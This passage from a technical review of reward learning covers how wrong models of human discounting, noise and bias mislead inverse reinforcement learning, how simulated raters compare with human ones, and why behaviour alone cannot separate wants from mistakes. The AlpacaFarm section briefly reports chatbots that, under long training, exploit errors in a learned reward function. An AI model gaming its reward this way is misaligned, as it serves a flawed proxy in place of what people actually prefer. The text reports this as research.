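plus some technical conditions, including that the learner also gets within ε when its model is right. For the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models, they show that the tolerated people are those who behave just as the model predicts for a slightly different reward function.

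### A discount that is wrong by 0.01

Their 2024 results show that if the assumed discount factor differs from the person's at all, none of the standard models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This contradicts what they had presumed the year before.

The mug carrier shows why. Her discount is 0.9, but suppose the learner assumes 0.89. If it knows every reward except the carpet's, it infers −2.08 instead of −2, a small error. If it knows none of the rewards, it can also explain her trips with −892.08 for stepping onto the carpet and 1,010 for loading the mug from the living room. With a discount of 0.89, these two rewards nearly cancel, and the living-room trip returns 6.8 and the hall trip 7.9, which is the correct difference of 1.1. With the same rewards and her real discount of 0.9, the living-room trip returns 16.9 and the hall trip 8.1, so a robot that plans with the correct discount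 will cross the carpet.

The extra numbers are potential shaping for the wrong discount, so a robot that plans with 0.89 would avoid this particular failure. However, the person's true reward function might contain a pair of large rewards that cancel at 0.9 but not at 0.89. Skalse and Abate prove that there is no guarantee, whichever discount we use to judge the result.

The result is similar when the learner is wrong about the environment. In Skalse and Abate's example, a person walks on a slippery grid, and the learner thinks the ground is firm. Even rare slips can mislead the learner. Suppose the person slides diagonally forwards on one in a hundred steps to the right. Her reward may be 1 for every move to the right, straight or diagonal, or it may be −1 for a straight move and 199 for a diagonal one. Both average 1 per step to the right, so she behaves the same way, and the learner concludes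 that going right is good. If the second reward function is the true one, a robot on firm ground should never go right.

In both examples, a smaller mistake in the model needs larger rewards to do the same damage. Ruling out implausibly large rewards could therefore limit the damage, and we may have good reason to think that nobody gets a reward of 199 for slipping. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the set of possible reward functions could remove some of these failures. However, it is difficult to do this without also excluding the true reward function.

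### People who change their minds as time passes

So far the discount factor has been the same at every step. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to the hyperbolic discounting in Evans and colleagues' examples, where a reward after t steps counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines what a learner can infer from people who discount this way.

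In one example, a person decides whether to join a gym. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising then gives −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards gives 30. At either of the first two stages, she can go home instead for a reward of 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining and exercising looks better than going home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

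Her behavior depends on how she handles the conflict. A *resolute* person sticks to her original plan and exercises. A *naive* person buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that she would go home, so she never joins. The three behave alike only if discounting is exponential, the one form that never produces such reversals.

A learner that assumes exponential discounting can infer the wrong reward for the naive person. With β = 1, she joins 73 per cent of the time and, after joining, goes home 73 per cent of the time. Going home has a known reward of 0, so the learner infers that she gets no benefit from what follows the purchase. It can then explain her joining only if she enjoys buying memberships, so it assigns the purchase a reward of 1, when the true reward is −1.

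Skalse and Abate leave this kind of mistake to future work. They assume that the learner has the right discount function and ask what the data still leave undetermined. For noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated person, the data determine the reward only up to a modified form of potential shaping. As a result, in almost any environment that is certain to end, the learner can't work out which policy would be best for a robot that discounts exponentially, unless the robot and the person discount the first step of delay equally. A more realistic model of the person is therefore not enough for the learner to work out what a more patient robot should do for her.

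### People who hardly care

Skalse and Abate (2024) also examine what happens if the person's choice probabilities differ slightly from the model's, for whatever reason. The question matters even when the model is right, because a learner has to estimate those probabilities from a limited number of trips.

They prove that a model can cope with small changes in behaviour exactly when reward functions that are far apart always produce behaviour that is far apart. They then show that no continuous model has this property, and the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models are both continuous. (A model is continuous if small changes in the numbers of a reward function cause only small changes in behaviour.)

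A Boltzmann-rational carrier with β = 1 chooses the hall over the living room 50.25 per cent of the time if the hall's reward is 0.01 higher, and 49.75 per cent of the time if it is 0.01 lower. The learner would need about 150,000 trips to be reasonably sure which room is better, and a slight tendency to drift towards the nearer door would mislead it. If this is her only decision, the STARC distance between the two reward functions is 1, the maximum.

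But she loses only 0.01 if the robot picks the wrong door. STARC scales every reward function to the same length, so it doesn't reflect how little she cares. Skalse and Abate accept that reward functions close to zero are not much of a worry, but they point out that requiring larger rewards doesn't help, because a reward function can combine a lot of potential shaping with a tiny real preference. A person with that reward function doesn't care much either, at least while the robot works in the same environment with the same discount. This seems the least worrying of their negative results in practice.

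### Why one group is hopeful and the other is not

When the model of the person assumes the wrong discount, Hong and colleagues bound the resulting error in the learned reward, and their bound shrinks to zero as the mistake in the discount does. Skalse and Abate prove that no useful guarantee exists. Both results can be right, though they seem to conflict, because the two groups look for different kinds of guarantee.

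The most important difference is that Hong and colleagues assume that only one θ fits the person's behaviour. The mug example suggests that ambiguity and wrong models are connected, although Hong and colleagues treat them as separate subjects. The ambiguity between the rewards of −892.08 and 1,010 is harmless while everyone uses the same discount, but it leads to a wrong decision when the discount is wrong. Assuming that only one θ fits also removes the cause of the failures that Skalse and Abate describe.

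Their experiments leave it out too, because each has only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so the learner cannot infer large rewards that cancel each other. The mug carrier's learner was also only 0.08 off when it had one number to find.

The groups also measure errors differently. The distance between two values of θ is a sensible measure for a landing pad, because a robot that aims slightly to one side will land slightly to one side. For a list of rewards, the distance can be large even when nothing is wrong, as with the person who has 10 and −2 and the person who has 20 and −2.9. Hong and colleagues chose this measure because it doesn't depend on where the robot will work. They recognise that a new environment can magnify any small disagreement between two reward functions. STARC doesn't solve that problem, because it compares policies in one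 environment at a time.

A guarantee of the kind Skalse and Abate study fails if a single pair of reward functions violates it, even if the learner would do well with nearly all others. They note that if the true reward function very probably belongs to a smaller set, such as the set of simple reward functions, and the learner picks only from that set, then a guarantee for that set holds with the same probability. They don't identify a realistic set for which the standard models satisfy the guarantee.

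An engineer who needs to find only a few weights, for a list of features they have good reason to trust, is therefore closer to the setting Hong and colleagues studied, while someone who trains a large network to give a reward to every step is closer to Skalse and Abate's. Such a network may favour simple functions and so avoid numbers like −892.08, but neither group tested this.

### Biases that reveal more than perfect choices

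A wrong model of a biased person can be worse than having no data. Chan, Critch and Dragan (*Human irrationality*, 2021) simulated people with a range of biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and overestimating their own control. Each simulated person moved around a small random environment with ten situations. The learner started with 64 equally likely reward functions and updated their probabilities after seeing the person's actions. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

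When the learner knew the person's bias exactly, biased people were often more informative than optimal ones. With the longest recordings, every type of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some strength at which the learner did better than with an optimal person. Because this comparison uses the best of several strengths for each type, it shows only that a bias can help the learner, not that it usually does.

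The clearest example is a simulated driver who has to merge between two cars. The learner considers four reward functions, which differ in how much she cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges much the same way under all four, so the learner learns almost nothing from watching her. A driver who plans only three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, and merges if she doesn't. After watching the three-step driver, the learner gives the true reward function a typical probability of 50 per cent, up from 25.

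Chan and colleagues also prove that in some tasks a learner can recover the full reward function from the behavior of a Boltzmann-rational person, who makes mistakes, but can learn nothing about it from the behavior of an optimal person. This advantage likewise depends on the learner modeling the mistakes correctly.

When the learner instead assumed that every biased person was Boltzmann-rational, it did much worse. Using the wrong model affected the results far more than which bias the person had. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the person and keep its original 64 equal probabilities. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is too far away for her to take into account. The learner concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

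A roughly correct model of the person was often enough. A learner given the type of bias but not its strength usually still did much better than one that used the Boltzmann assumption. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, for example a low discount factor when the person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps. Similarly, for the person choosing between 1 now and 4 later, a learner that models her as impatient, but with a discount factor of 0.6 instead of 0.5, infers 2.31 for the later reward and still ranks the two rewards correctly.

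These experiments also considered only a small number of possible reward functions, which was the main limitation of Hong and colleagues' tests. Chan and colleagues deliberately used only simulated people, each with one bias, because real people have several biases at once and an experimenter has no independent record of what they want.

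## Testing algorithms with simulated raters

Researchers often test reward-learning algorithms with simulated raters, programs that answer in place of people. The experimenter chooses the reward function the answers are based on, so they can use the same function to measure how good the learned behaviour is.

Simulated raters are also much cheaper than people. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues say that research on learning from human feedback often does without humans because user studies are costly and complex, and *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) gives cost as its own reason. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) mentions scale and reproducibility. Its largest dataset uses all 52,326 possible pairs from 324 recordings. At five seconds per comparison, a person would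 need about 73 hours to judge them all, and another laboratory could not repeat the experiment and get the same answers.

The drawback of simulated raters is that their answers come from a rule, often the same one the learner assumes. Suppose a program uses the Boltzmann rule to compute comparisons of mug trips from rewards of 10 and −2, and a learner that assumes the same rule recovers those rewards. This shows that the learner's calculations work and how many comparisons it needs. But the result would be the same if no human had ever chosen that way, so it isn't evidence that people follow the rule.

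Simulation can test a learner's assumptions about people if the simulated raters are built to violate them. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling* gave its simulated raters reward functions that depend on earlier events, which a learner can't work out from the current situation alone. A person who watches a whole recording remembers such events, so this test can expose a learner that ignores them. Marklund and Van Roy's simulated rater who believed walls were passable served a similar purpose. Tests like these show what would happen if people behaved in a certain way, but finding out whether they do requires data from real people.

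### The six raters of B-Pref

Early tests mostly used a perfect rater, who always picks the clip with the higher total reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered this unrealistic and built a benchmark with six simulated raters, all versions of one short program. Given two clips of equal length, the program

1. discards the question if neither clip's total reward reaches a certain threshold, as a person might when both clips are hopeless;
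2. answers "equal" if the totals differ by less than a second threshold;
3. otherwise picks one of the clips by the Boltzmann rule;
4. flips the answer with probability ε, to represent slips.

In the third step, the rule compares weighted totals instead of plain ones:

W(A) = Σ γ^(H − t) · r(t)

H is the number of steps in the clip and r(t) is the reward at step t. Here the discount γ gives less weight to earlier rewards instead of later ones, because people may remember the end of a clip best. With γ at 0.9, the reward 20 steps before the end gets 12 per cent as much weight as the last one.

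Suppose the raters compare two three-step clips of the mug carrier. In the first, she crosses the carpet, loads the mug and then stands still, for rewards of −2, 10 and 0. In the second, she goes through the hall, for rewards of 0, 0 and 10. The totals are 8 and 10. Each rater differs from the perfect one in a single setting. (Lee and colleagues' thresholds depend on the task, so the two in the table are invented.)

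| Rater | Setting | Answer about the two clips |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Perfect | Always the hall |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | The hall 88% of the time |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Always the hall (10 against 7.4) |
| Skipping | Discards the question if both totals are below 12 | No answer |
| Equal | Ignores differences below 3 | "Equal" |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | The hall 90% of the time |

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle, skipping and equal raters, who never give a wrong label, but often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken raters. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, the raters who could skip a question or answer "equal" were more useful than the oracle, who always had to choose.

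Both algorithms assume that raters follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and no myopia. They learned better from the oracle, who never errs, than from the stochastic rater, even though only the stochastic rater fits that assumption exactly. A good score on this benchmark therefore depends more on how many labels are correct than on whether the learner has the right model of the rater.

The number of wrong labels also depends on the units of reward. With β set to 1, the stochastic rater picks the better of two clips 52 per cent of the time when their total rewards differ by 0.1. If the benchmark's designers had made every reward ten times larger, the same rater would pick the better clip 73 per cent of the time. Setting β to 1 is therefore a claim about how careful people are only if someone has justified the units.

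All six raters judge a clip by the rewards inside it. None considers where the clip leads, although the subjects in the delivery study did, and none has false beliefs or repeats mistakes out of habit. Lee and colleagues accept that each rater alone may not model real behaviour exactly, and suggest combining several irrationalities in one rater. That would make the labels messier, but it wouldn't add any of these missing features.

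### Simulated raters in 2026

Five years later, researchers still use these raters. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed a method that sorts users into a few groups and trains one policy for each. They tested it on 30 scripted users, each with three weights for features such as energy efficiency, posture and a regular gait. A user labels a clip "good" if its weighted score, which lies between 0 and 1, is above 0.5.

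To make the simulated users more like people, Kim and colleagues added noise based on B-Pref. For each label, they applied one of the five kinds of imperfection, chosen at random. They tested two noise levels, which altered 16 and 28 per cent of the labels. Their method largely kept its lead over the alternatives at both levels. They left tests with real human preferences to future work.

An error rate of 16 per cent sounds like a careful imitation of human raters, but the errors themselves are strange. For the stochastic kind of noise, the user says "good" with probability

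1 / (1 + exp(−β · (score − 0.5)))

At the milder setting, where β is 1, a faultless clip (score 1) is labelled "good" 62 per cent of the time and a worthless clip (score 0) 38 per cent of the time. No attentive person would be so unsure about the best and worst possible clips. This kind of noise applies to one label in five and makes at least 38 per cent of those wrong, so it should account for about half or more of the altered labels.

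Researchers sometimes justify their noise levels by how often people disagree. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites a realistic rate of about 25 per cent. It also reports that some established methods lose up to 73 per cent of their performance on particular datasets as the error rate rises from 0 to 20 per cent. But the disagreement rate can overstate the error rate. If two raters each err independently on 15 per cent of questions, they disagree on about 25 per cent. If they have different tastes, as many raters of chatbots seem to, they can disagree that often without erring at all.

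Even with the correct error rate, the test wouldn't be realistic, because it also matters which labels are wrong. When errors are random, a learner can average them out by collecting more labels. The raters who thought the robot hand was holding the ball all made the same mistake, and asking more people like them would only have made the learner more confident in the wrong answer. B-Pref's mistaken rater can't produce such errors, because it flips each label independently of what the clip shows.

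Some researchers separate the rule that makes the labels from the rule the learner uses. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to adapt to a new task from a few comparisons. They generate synthetic comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula but stress that their learning algorithm doesn't assume this formula. This improves the algorithm's design more than it strengthens the evidence, because an algorithm that doesn't explicitly use a formula can still do worse on labels that violate it.

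### Human and simulated labels on the same tasks

The most direct way to check a simulated rater is to train the same algorithm once on simulated labels and once on human ones. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Christiano and co-authors, did this for seven Atari video games, with 5,500 questions to human raters. On most of the games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer simulated labels.

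Christiano and co-authors suggest that people made errors, that different workers labelled the same run inconsistently, or that they worked at an uneven pace. An uneven pace is unrelated to how people choose, but if most of the labels arrive while the program is stuck in one part of the game, it learns little about the rest. A simulated rater never causes this problem because it answers on demand.

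In one game, Qbert, the program never got past the first level with human labels, although simulated labels eventually brought it close to the results of ordinary reinforcement learning. Short clips of Qbert may be confusing to watch. With a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, human labels worked better than simulated ones. The experimenters had asked the raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to walk. The benchmark's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. The human raters did better here because they applied a different standard from the simulated rater's, and that difference is hard to describe as either accuracy or error.

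In 2023, *Preference Transformer* introduced a reward model that can account for earlier moments in a clip and weight some moments more than others. Its main tests used real human preferences, and it solved control tasks on which earlier approaches failed. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) collected crowdworkers' feedback on more than 30 tasks and reported that agents trained on it were competitive with agents trained on carefully designed rewards. Both results are encouraging about human labels, but they don't show that simulated labels would have given the same results.

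In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested whether synthetic labels can stand in for labels from a crowd of people. They used three tasks, in which a simulated body had to stand, walk or run, and found that synthetic labels are a good proxy for human ones in some circumstances. Performance was higher with human labels early in training but higher with synthetic labels at the end, so which labels look better depends on when training stops. Training only on examples where the human raters largely agreed made no meaningful difference. They conclude that synthetic labels are justified for developing methods and testing their components.

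Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a more recent comparison in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, VOTP, starts with only ten labelled pairs of clips. It uses a network trained on videos to find similar clips among thousands of unlabelled pairs, and gives those pairs matching labels. The agent then learns only from a fixed set of recordings.

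The table shows the results with scripted and human labels. The last column shows what the same kind of agent achieves when every reward is zero. This agent can still do well because it mostly imitates the recordings.

| Task | Scripted labels | Human labels | All rewards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, half expert recordings | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walking, recordings from an agent in training | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
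| Walking, half expert recordings | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

The averages differ by only about three points, and they combine success rates on the arm tasks with normalised scores on the others. The whole difference comes from the two walking tasks. On the other five, human labels average 75.6 and scripted labels 75.2. On the walking task with expert recordings, the agent did worse with human labels (90.8) than with no reward to learn from (100.7).

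That drop is too large to be explained by random variation between training runs, because the standard deviation over five runs was 2.2 with scripted labels and 7.0 with human ones. But if the human test also used ten labelled pairs, as the main experiments did, a few unusual answers could have caused the drop, since VOTP spreads each answer to many other clips. Repeating the training doesn't show whether other people or other pairs would have led to the same result.

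Only four participants, none of them roboticists, gave all the human labels for the four arm tasks. The labels for hopping and walking came from the *Preference Transformer* dataset. Luu and colleagues' table seems to contain a copying error. It lists the scripted results for both the plate and the puck as 57.6 with a standard deviation of 5.4, but elsewhere the paper gives the puck's standard deviation as 7.4. The puck's mean is the same in both places, so the average isn't affected.

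More importantly, the table leaves out a second set of hopping recordings, which came from an agent in training. Luu and colleagues used human labels for this set in their main experiments because scripted labels didn't work with any of the methods, even in large numbers. The comparison therefore omits the case in which simulated raters failed most clearly. An agent trained directly on the scripted reward scored 87.5, so the reward itself wasn't bad. One possible explanation, which Luu and colleagues don't test, is that a clip can have a high total reward even though the robot is about to fall over at the end. A person would notice this, but the scripted rater only adds up the rewards.

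All these scores also favour the scripted rater in one respect, because they measure success by the same reward function that produced its labels. If a human rater preferred a steady gait to a fast one, the walking robot would score lower for correctly learning that preference.

### Lower scores and different winners

Researchers mostly use simulated raters to decide which algorithm is better, so a lower score with human labels may not matter. If human labels lower every algorithm's score by five points, the same one still wins. But if they lower some scores much more than others, the algorithm that wins with simulated raters may not be the best one with human labels.

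Luu and colleagues compared human labels with scripted ones only for VOTP, so their results can't show whether human labels would change how it ranks against other algorithms. With scripted labels on the walking task with expert recordings, VOTP scored 108.1 and another algorithm, LiRE, scored 109.7. With human labels, VOTP scored 90.8. If LiRE's score fell as much, the two would still be close, but if it didn't fall, LiRE would lead by about 19 points.

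The hopping task with human labels does allow a comparison of algorithms, but only on that task. VOTP scored highest at 91.1, just ahead of FTB at 90.5. SURF, which generates extra labels with its own reward model, scored 9.3, far below the 36.5 of a simple method that used only the original ten labels. SURF also scored below the simple method on the other hopping task, where the labels were scripted, so the task is at least as likely as the human labels to explain its low score.

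Some design advice from B-Pref might not carry over to human raters. On the four-legged robot, PEBBLE learned best when it was trained on pairs of clips whose predicted ranking was uncertain. The equal rater labeled more of these pairs equal than it did under other ways of choosing questions, but the robot still achieved higher returns. This rater can compute exactly whether two clips' total rewards are within its threshold. A person watching two clips of a stumbling robot can't, and may answer the hardest questions least reliably.

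Orsini and colleagues found that an algorithm's best settings change when demonstrations come from people instead of trained agents. For comparisons, the best-known test of whether the best-performing algorithm changes comes from research on chatbots, where the simulated raters are language models.

### Language models as raters

A scripted rater needs a reward function that a program can compute. No such function exists for the quality of a chatbot's answer, so researchers ask a language model which of two answers is better. Some researchers now also use language models as raters for control tasks. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) note that most work on such tasks relies on scripted raters with privileged access to a predefined reward, but their own method gets feedback from a language model.

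Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, a system for developing chatbot training methods with simulated feedback. When a chatbot trains for a long time to maximise a reward function learned from human labels, people first like its answers more and then less, because the chatbot begins to exploit errors in the reward function. They found that this decline didn't appear when the labels came from a single simulated rater: GPT-4, the strongest model available, given one good prompt and answering as consistently as possible. A developer who relied on those labels would have thought that longer training was safe.

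*AlpacaFarm* therefore uses 13 simulated raters, which combine different models and prompts, and flips 25 per cent of their labels at random. With this variation and noise, the decline appeared in simulation too. Dubois and colleagues also trained and evaluated a range of methods with simulated feedback and again with human feedback. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that simulated raters can identify the method that performs best with human feedback. But the evidence comes from one set of instructions and from 2023 models, and the methods differed a lot in quality, which makes a ranking easier to reproduce.

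The random flips are still a poor model of human error, because they are as common when one answer is far better as when the two are nearly the same. The mistakes of the rater who errs one time in five have the same flaw. The differences between the 13 raters help a little, because the raters are more likely to disagree about close pairs.

*Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024) points out that language models also differ in their error rates, and so in the quality of the rewards learned from their feedback. A result obtained with one model as the rater may therefore not hold for another, apart from any difference between models and people.

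A different problem arises when a language model has to predict people's choices, including their mistakes. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) compared several models' predictions with a large dataset of human choices between gambles. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher average payout more consistently than they really do. The models also chose that gamble too consistently when they simulated a person making the choice.

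Reward learning from a simulated rater that is more rational than people would exaggerate how much people care about the difference between options. If people pick the better of two options 75 per cent of the time but the simulated rater picks it 95 per cent of the time, the reward gap inferred with β = 1 rises from 1.1 to 2.9. Lowering β could correct this for one pair, but not for all pairs if the simulated rater is too rational about some kinds of choice and not others.

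Liu and colleagues also found that the models interpret other people's choices much as humans do, because humans too tend to assume that others are rational. A language model may therefore be a better substitute for someone inferring the reason for a choice than for the person making it.

The models in that study are now old, but the problem seems to persist in newer ones. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2026 which found that training a language model to be an assistant makes it less predictive of human choices. The paper also shows why learning from preferences can have this effect. Suppose half of all people would answer a question briefly and half thoroughly, but people prefer to receive the thorough answer, so its reward is higher by 1. If a model starts with the same even split and the penalty for moving away from it has a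 weight of 1, training makes the model answer thoroughly 73 per cent of the time. People then get the answer they prefer more often, but the model no longer matches how they would answer themselves.

Yuan and colleagues' experiments used answers and preferences from people. The more weight training gave to preferred answers, the lower the probability the models assigned to new human answers, compared with models trained on all the answers equally. These experiments concern what models write, and a model that writes unlike a person might still judge answers as a person would. But Yuan and colleagues also tried asking the model to answer as different personas, which resembles *AlpacaFarm*'s use of varied prompts. This changed the model's average style but recovered less of the variation between people who answer the same question. Training the model directly on human answers recovered more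 of both the average human style and the variation.

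## Ways to rely less on the assumptions

No simple rule describes how people choose, so one option is to have the learner infer, from what a person does, both what she wants and how her wants turn into choices. No one would then have to list every bias in advance or guess which ones matter.

### Why behaviour can't separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this can't work without further assumptions. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. (The planner is a behavioural model under another name.) A pair explains the person's policy π if

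p(R) = π

Every reward function can be paired with a planner to explain the person's policy π, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward. The learner therefore can't rule out any reward function, even from a complete description of what the person would do in every situation.

Suppose the mug carrier always takes the hall. Besides the explanation that she plans well and dislikes the carpet, these three also fit perfectly:

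- She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. She gets 1 for each action she in fact takes and 0 for any other.
- She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. She gets −1 for each action she in fact takes and 0 for any other.
- She wants nothing, and takes the hall regardless.

If the first explanation is right, the robot should copy her exactly, including her mistakes. If the second is right, it should avoid doing anything she does, and if the third is right, it doesn't matter what the robot does. Watching her in more houses wouldn't help, because all three explanations can fit whatever she does there.

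When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. A program can compute π from any pair that explains the person's behaviour by applying p to R, so no program that writes out such a pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But each of the three odd explanations consists of π and a line or two of extra code, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.

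If we take the true explanation of a person's behaviour, reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. So we can't use a preference for simple explanations to tell whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it.

These results depend on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which a single symbol stands for the true explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably longer than the odd ones, because it must include details such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They don't prove this, but even if they are wrong, the true explanation is only about as short as the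 odd ones.

People constantly infer what others want, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. They suggest giving a learner a few such assumptions and letting it infer the rest.

### Learning biases with a few assumptions

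In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well this works. Their learner assumes that a person plans the same way in all similar tasks. One version also uses some tasks where what she wants is already known, much as Reddy and colleagues did when they estimated people's beliefs. The other version instead assumes that her planning is close to optimal.

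The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. In the first version, the learner trains the network on the tasks with known rewards until it reproduces the person's behaviour. The learner then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward function for each new task until the network's policy matches the person's. In the second version, the learner trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

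Shah and colleagues tried this on simulated demonstrators in small grids. Six demonstrators made no random errors: an optimal one, a short-sighted one, two who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and two with hyperbolic discounting. Six more were the same but with Boltzmann noise added. The table shows the return a robot got by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over each group.

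| How the learner models the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87 | 47 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 |
| Network trained on the demonstrator, with some rewards known | 87 | 92 |
| Network that starts out optimal and adapts to the demonstrator | 87 | 86 |
| Exact planner that is close to optimal | 96 | 48 |

Over all 12 demonstrators, the two learners that adapted averaged 90 and 86 per cent, against 80 for the network that assumed Boltzmann-rationality and 67 for the one that assumed optimality. But most of this advantage comes from not having to guess whether the demonstrator is noisy, since someone who always chose the better of the two fixed networks for each demonstrator would also average 86. Only the learner with known rewards did better, and it was given the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks.

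The learner in the last row plans by exact calculation instead of with a network. It did better than every network on the six demonstrators without noise, even though its model was wrong for five of them. Shah and colleagues conclude that learning a demonstrator's biases helps much less than a network's imprecise planning hurts. Their table supports this for demonstrators without noise, but the exact planner did far worse than the adaptive networks on the noisy ones. The networks date from 2019, and better ones would lose less from imprecise planning.

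When the second version skipped the step of imitating an optimal agent, the robot got only 3 per cent of the maximum. The reason, by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, is that a network that can represent any planner can fit the data just as well by minimising a reversed reward function.

Shah and colleagues programmed the demonstrators in these tests, so the assumption that a person plans the same way across tasks held. They call it a strong assumption for real people, who probably have different habits and rules of thumb for different tasks.

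### Fitting the rationality coefficient

A more modest approach is to keep the Boltzmann rule and estimate only β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues do this with a calibration phase in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). They tell a person which reward function to pursue, record her choices, and find the β that makes those choices most likely. They then use this β to infer her reward function in other tasks.

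They find that overestimating β does much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a learner thinks it equally likely that the carpet's reward is −2 or 0. The true value is −2 and the carrier's true β is 1, but on the first trip she crosses the carpet, as she does a quarter of the time. A learner that assumes the correct β then gives the wrong value, 0, a probability of 74 per cent. A learner that assumes β = 0.2 gives it 55 per cent, while one that assumes β = 5 gives it 99.6 per cent, because a carrier with a β of 5 would almost never cross a carpet she disliked.

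In general, if a person makes a choice that is worse than the best one by an amount Δ, then

P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−β · Δ)

so the probability of the evidence under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A learner with too low a β learns slowly, but it doesn't draw strong conclusions from a slip.

Even when a person makes no mistakes, fitting a reward function to her choices can exaggerate her preferences. If she picks A over B, the best fit at any positive β is whichever reward function puts A furthest ahead, even if she only slightly prefers it. That function still has A and B in the right order, which is often all a robot needs. But Ghosal and colleagues go too far when they also argue that a low β is harmless for such a person because her true reward function is a best fit at any β.

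In the simulations, simulated people moved around a grid with tiles in four colours, and the learner had to infer each colour's value from five demonstrations, comparisons or decisions to stop a robot. When people were much noisier than β = 1, a learner with a fitted β chose far better behaviour than one that assumed β = 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true value. When people were more reliable than β = 1, the learner that assumed β = 1 behaved about as well as the others but inferred the rewards less accurately. The advice to guess a low β is therefore more useful for getting good behaviour than for measuring how strong people's preferences are.

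Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong β never changes how the learned reward function ranks policies, provided the learner has unlimited data and can compensate for the wrong β by scaling all rewards up or down. The theorem doesn't contradict these results, because Ghosal and colleagues' learner had only five answers and was limited to reward functions of one fixed size.

Fitting β can also compensate for some systematic biases. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person who was short-sighted and also gave too much weight to the most intense moments. They measured how much return a robot lost by using the inferred rewards, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than random. The loss was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 when the learner knew the exact biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so fitting β clearly helped, but the difference between fitting β and knowing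 the biases could be due to chance.

Fitting β didn't help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The β that best fits an optimist's choices changes with her reward function, so the value from the calibration phase is wrong for the next task. A short-sighted person's choices, by contrast, look like those of a noisy but rational person with roughly the same β, whatever her reward function. Very strong short-sightedness or optimism caused another problem, because all reward functions then fitted the person's behaviour about equally well.

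Ghosal and colleagues tested this with seven people, who gave demonstrations on a slippery grid, where steering was difficult, and answered comparisons, which were easy. Fitting β improved what the program learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request, since a program that assumes β = 1 for both kinds doesn't account for the demonstrations being less reliable.

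Seven people is a small sample, and the method assumes that people will adopt a reward function on request. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult outside an experiment. People may also be more or less careful with an assigned goal than with their own.

### Changing how people answer

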